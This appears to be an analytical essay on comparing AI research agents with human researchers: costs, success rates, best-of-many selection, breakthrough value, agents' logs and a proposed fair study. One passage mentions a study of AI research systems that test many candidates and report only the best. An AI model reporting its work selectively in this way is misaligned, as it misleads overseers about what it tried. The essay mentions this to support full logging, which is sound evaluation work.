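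The dollar cost per success is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time therefore cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. If every test also needs $10 of processor time, a success costs $6,050 with a researcher and about $320 with an agent.

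Including the cost of checking cuts the agent's advantage from 19-fold to 2.4-fold. At $150 an hour, the checks add $1,800 to each real success from the human and $2,925 to each from the agent. The agent's figure is higher because it produces more false successes.

The agent is cheaper per success only when a test costs less than about $320, because it needs 20 tests per success and the human needs five. A low success rate is therefore a much bigger problem for an agent that trains large models than for one that runs half-hour experiments.

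| Count | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per idea proposed | 4% | 1.25% |
| Successes per idea tested | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of any success per direction | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| Share of submitted papers that are right | 83% | 51% |
| Human hours per real success | 52 | 20 |
| Cost per real success, $10 tests | $7,850 | $3,200 |
| Cost per real success, $10,000 tests | $57,800 | $203,000 |

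Cost comparisons need to include every cost, and the wage can matter as much as anything the researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. Si and colleagues paid the people who carried out ideas $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. If all human work were valued at $20 an hour and each test cost $10, the agent's advantage would be only about 1.5-fold.

The agents' costs are also hard to compare. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* reports that 39 papers written with Claude Code, a general coding agent, received an average score of 5.45 from an AI reviewer, while 102 papers from FARS, a specialized system, averaged 5.06. The Claude Code papers used a $200 subscription, or about $5 per paper, and the FARS papers used a $186,000 budget, or about $1,800 per paper. But the $200 is a retail price, and providing the computing may have cost far more or less.

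Processor time avoids the problem of wages. Jaffe and Sherburn gave humans and models the same 40 hours on one processor and the same coding agent to implement their experiments. They compared how much processor time each side needed to reach the same score. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Even in these matched tests, the conclusion depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the ratio for the leading models has doubled about every three months, much faster than before. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring processor time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so 32 model runs would cost about as much as one expert run.

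### The best of many tries

The side that tries more ideas will usually have the better top result, even if its ideas are no better on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four ideas is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 150 is 2.65 above it. If an agent tries 150 ideas and a human tries four, the agent's average idea could be 1.6 standard deviations worse than the human's, and their best results would still be about equal.

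Part of that advantage is measurement error. If noise accounts for half of the variation in scores, the true quality of the top-scoring idea is on average half as far above the mean as its score. The best of 150 would drop from 2.65 to about 1.3 on a re-test, and the best of four from 1.03 to about 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' reported score is too high for this reason.

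*ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research problems for AI agents, gives both the average and the best result of three runs. It reports that agents' best runs can occasionally match or exceed the best human results. The best result is relevant to a user who can run an agent three times and recognize which run did best, but a user who runs it once should expect the average.

Comparing a maximum with an average can favor humans too. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each problem and used only the best attempt as the human baseline, but averaged each model's results over six runs. Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts even though this method favored them.

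Chen and colleagues' results are also stronger evidence for the agents than the comparison of 150 agent methods with four human ideas suggests. On the four behaviors where a human idea scored above zero, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. At a steady pace, they would have tried about 27 methods by then. Running five agents for that long cost about $170, excluding processors, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. So the agents still win if both sides have the same budget. We don't know who would win if each side had four tries, or if the humans could have revised their ideas.

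### When a few ideas carry most of the value

A success rate gives every success the same weight. In the invented example, the agent has 9.4 times as many successes as the human, so the human contributes more only if an average human success is worth more than 9.4 times as much as an average agent success. This is possible because research ideas differ enormously in value.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied why language models came to need much less computing for the same performance. They removed common improvements from a small model one at a time and found that most had less than doubled its efficiency. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain they reconstructed up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training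 data. The figure is uncertain because they extrapolated from very small models to much larger ones.

A tally of successes gives the Transformer the same weight as a change that saves 5% of computing. Small experiments may also fail to show how much larger the Transformer's benefit is. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Someone who tested only the modest level would have badly underestimated the Transformer.

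Suppose one success in 100 is a breakthrough worth 100 ordinary successes. Breakthroughs then make up about half of the total value. But an agent with 150 tries at a 5% success rate has only a 7% chance of finding one, and a human with four tries at 20% has less than a 1% chance. Most comparisons of this size would contain no breakthrough on either side, so we cannot use them to judge who is better at finding breakthroughs. Some people believe that human taste shows mainly in rare, important ideas, and a test on a few dozen ordinary ideas would neither support nor refute that.

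When successes are common, a study can at least report the size of each gain as well as the number. A researcher with twenty gains of 1% has improved efficiency by 22% in total, while one with a single threefold gain and 99 failures has tripled it, despite a success rate of 1%.

### Two questions that humans had already answered

Kirgis and colleagues counted directions in what they call a shadow evaluation, which tested agents on the questions of two unpublished papers. One question was whether changing a language model's parameters can control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and gave one a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other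 a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Both questions came from projects that humans had already carried through to a conference submission. The study therefore excluded projects that humans had abandoned before producing a paper, but it counted every agent project from the first day, whatever the outcome.

Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence unless we know how often humans fail from the same starting point. If new teams of experienced researchers would get a good paper out of 30% of such questions, they would fail on both of two questions 49% of the time. At a 50% success rate, they would fail on both 25% of the time. Two failures would be surprising by the usual 5% standard only if the success rate exceeded 78%.

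The filter also helped the agents, because they received questions that had already led someone to a paper, while a researcher starting a project does not know whether there is anything to find. We can't say which effect was larger. The study had no new human team working under the same conditions as the agents, with the same questions, six days and the same budget.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that reviewers may have preferred their own approach. They also say that the choice of questions might limit how far the findings generalize, and that the original authors had much more time and used far more computing. They do not discuss that only completed human projects could enter the comparison, though they mention the related problem that the agents had to produce a paper and could not give up. A human team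 with nothing to show after six days would normally keep working or drop the project, and there would be no paper to review.

The study also doesn't report how the human papers scored on the same review form. The reviewers were well placed to recognize a bad answer to their own question, but we don't know how strictly they would have graded a competent answer from another human team.

### What the agents' logs add

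A good objection is that the agents made mistakes, visible in their logs, that would be mistakes however often humans fail. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and made no fundamental change in the remaining days. Both had used less than half of their model budget when they stopped. Their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

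These faults are strong evidence that the agents could have done better with the resources they had. Developers can also learn what to fix from the faults, which they cannot do from a failure rate. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped much, since the agents left so much of their budget unused, and the logs support this claim.

The logs are weaker evidence that humans would have done better. Researchers also give up on ideas after small tests, but they usually leave no log that anyone can examine. The team read the agents' logs knowing how the projects had ended, and acknowledges that it may have noticed the faults it expected more readily than others. Not every fault recurred when an experiment was repeated. In one repeat, GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole model budget in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused, but it still ran experiments that were too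 small.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. If the human projects began with much the same ideas, the difference came from how each side tested them and responded when they failed. The study is therefore better evidence that the agents are weak at revising and following up ideas than that they are weak at proposing them. A comparison of one-shot ideas would not have shown this weakness.

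### Rules for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, five things should be as similar as possible for humans and agents: the starting questions, the stage at which counting begins, the number of tries or the total cost, the right to revise, and the reporting of failures. Each of the main studies meets some of these conditions.

| | Si and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn | Kirgis and colleagues |
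|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting questions | Same topics | Same behaviors | Same problems | Same questions |
| Stage of counting | Randomly chosen proposals | Best agent method against best human idea | Best expert attempt against average model run | Finished human papers against new agent projects |
| Tries or cost | One project per idea | About 150 tries against about four | Same processor time, very different cost | Months of human work against six days |
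| Right to revise | Small changes only, on both sides | Agents only | Both | Both |
| Failures | 23 of 66 people left | Scores shown for both sides | Weaker expert attempts left out of the baseline | Agents' failures only |

Giving both sides the same starting questions can still favor one of them. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' performance on the study's processor-time measure fell to roughly half or less. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so we don't know whether they would have lost as much.

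A study usually cannot compare the two sides at both equal tries and equal cost. A comparison at equal tries tests the quality of ideas, while one at equal cost tests which side is the better investment. A study that records every attempt and its cost can report both comparisons. It can also plot the best result against the money spent, so readers can compare the two sides at their own budget.

Full reporting is hard to enforce. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 83% of the work it covered disclosed code but only 38% disclosed random seeds and records of the runs. Outsiders can use the code to run the winning method, but they need the records to see how many others the agent tried. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) investigated whether AI research systems test many candidates and report only the best. It required each system to keep a log of every trial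 and a history of all changes. Human researchers would need to keep the same kind of log.

### A study that begins on the first day

Kirgis and colleagues' method could meet all five conditions with some changes. The most important is to enroll human projects on the day they begin instead of after they have produced a paper. A participating laboratory would register each new question with a success criterion, then send it to the researcher who proposed it, a second researcher with similar experience, and an agent. The second researcher is needed because people may do better on questions they chose themselves. Agents could propose half of the questions, which would also test how well they choose problems, a skill that Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure.

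Each party would get the same sum, perhaps $10,000, to spend on wages, model use and processors. All three could revise their ideas or give up. The agent could use its money for dozens of attempts, but it would have to choose one result to submit before anyone outside the project scored it. Like a human researcher, it would benefit from many attempts only to the extent that it could recognize its best work.

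Reviewers would judge the submissions without knowing their source. Another team would re-test every claimed gain on new data against a tuned baseline and record the size of the gain. On a fixed date, the organizers would publish an outcome for every registered project, including those that ended without a result. The main analysis would count people who dropped out as having no result, and a second analysis would leave them out. How dropouts are counted matters because about a third of the people who started Si and colleagues' trial did not finish.

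To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 5%, the study would need about 75 projects in each of the three groups, at a total cost of about $2.3 million. Detecting a difference between 30% and 20% would take about 290 projects per group and nearly $9 million. Giving the same questions to all three groups might reduce these numbers somewhat, because some questions are easier than others for everyone.

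New AI models would probably appear before the human projects finished. The organizers could keep the questions and results private and give the same questions to later agents, so they would pay for the human work only once. Later agents would need to work without papers published after the human projects began, or they would have an unfair advantage.

Recruiting researchers may be harder than paying for the study. Many would hesitate to give a promising new question to a possible competitor, so the questions they registered might be worse than the ones they kept. Researchers who know their failures will all be public may also choose safer ideas, which would raise their success rate and perhaps lower the value of what they find.
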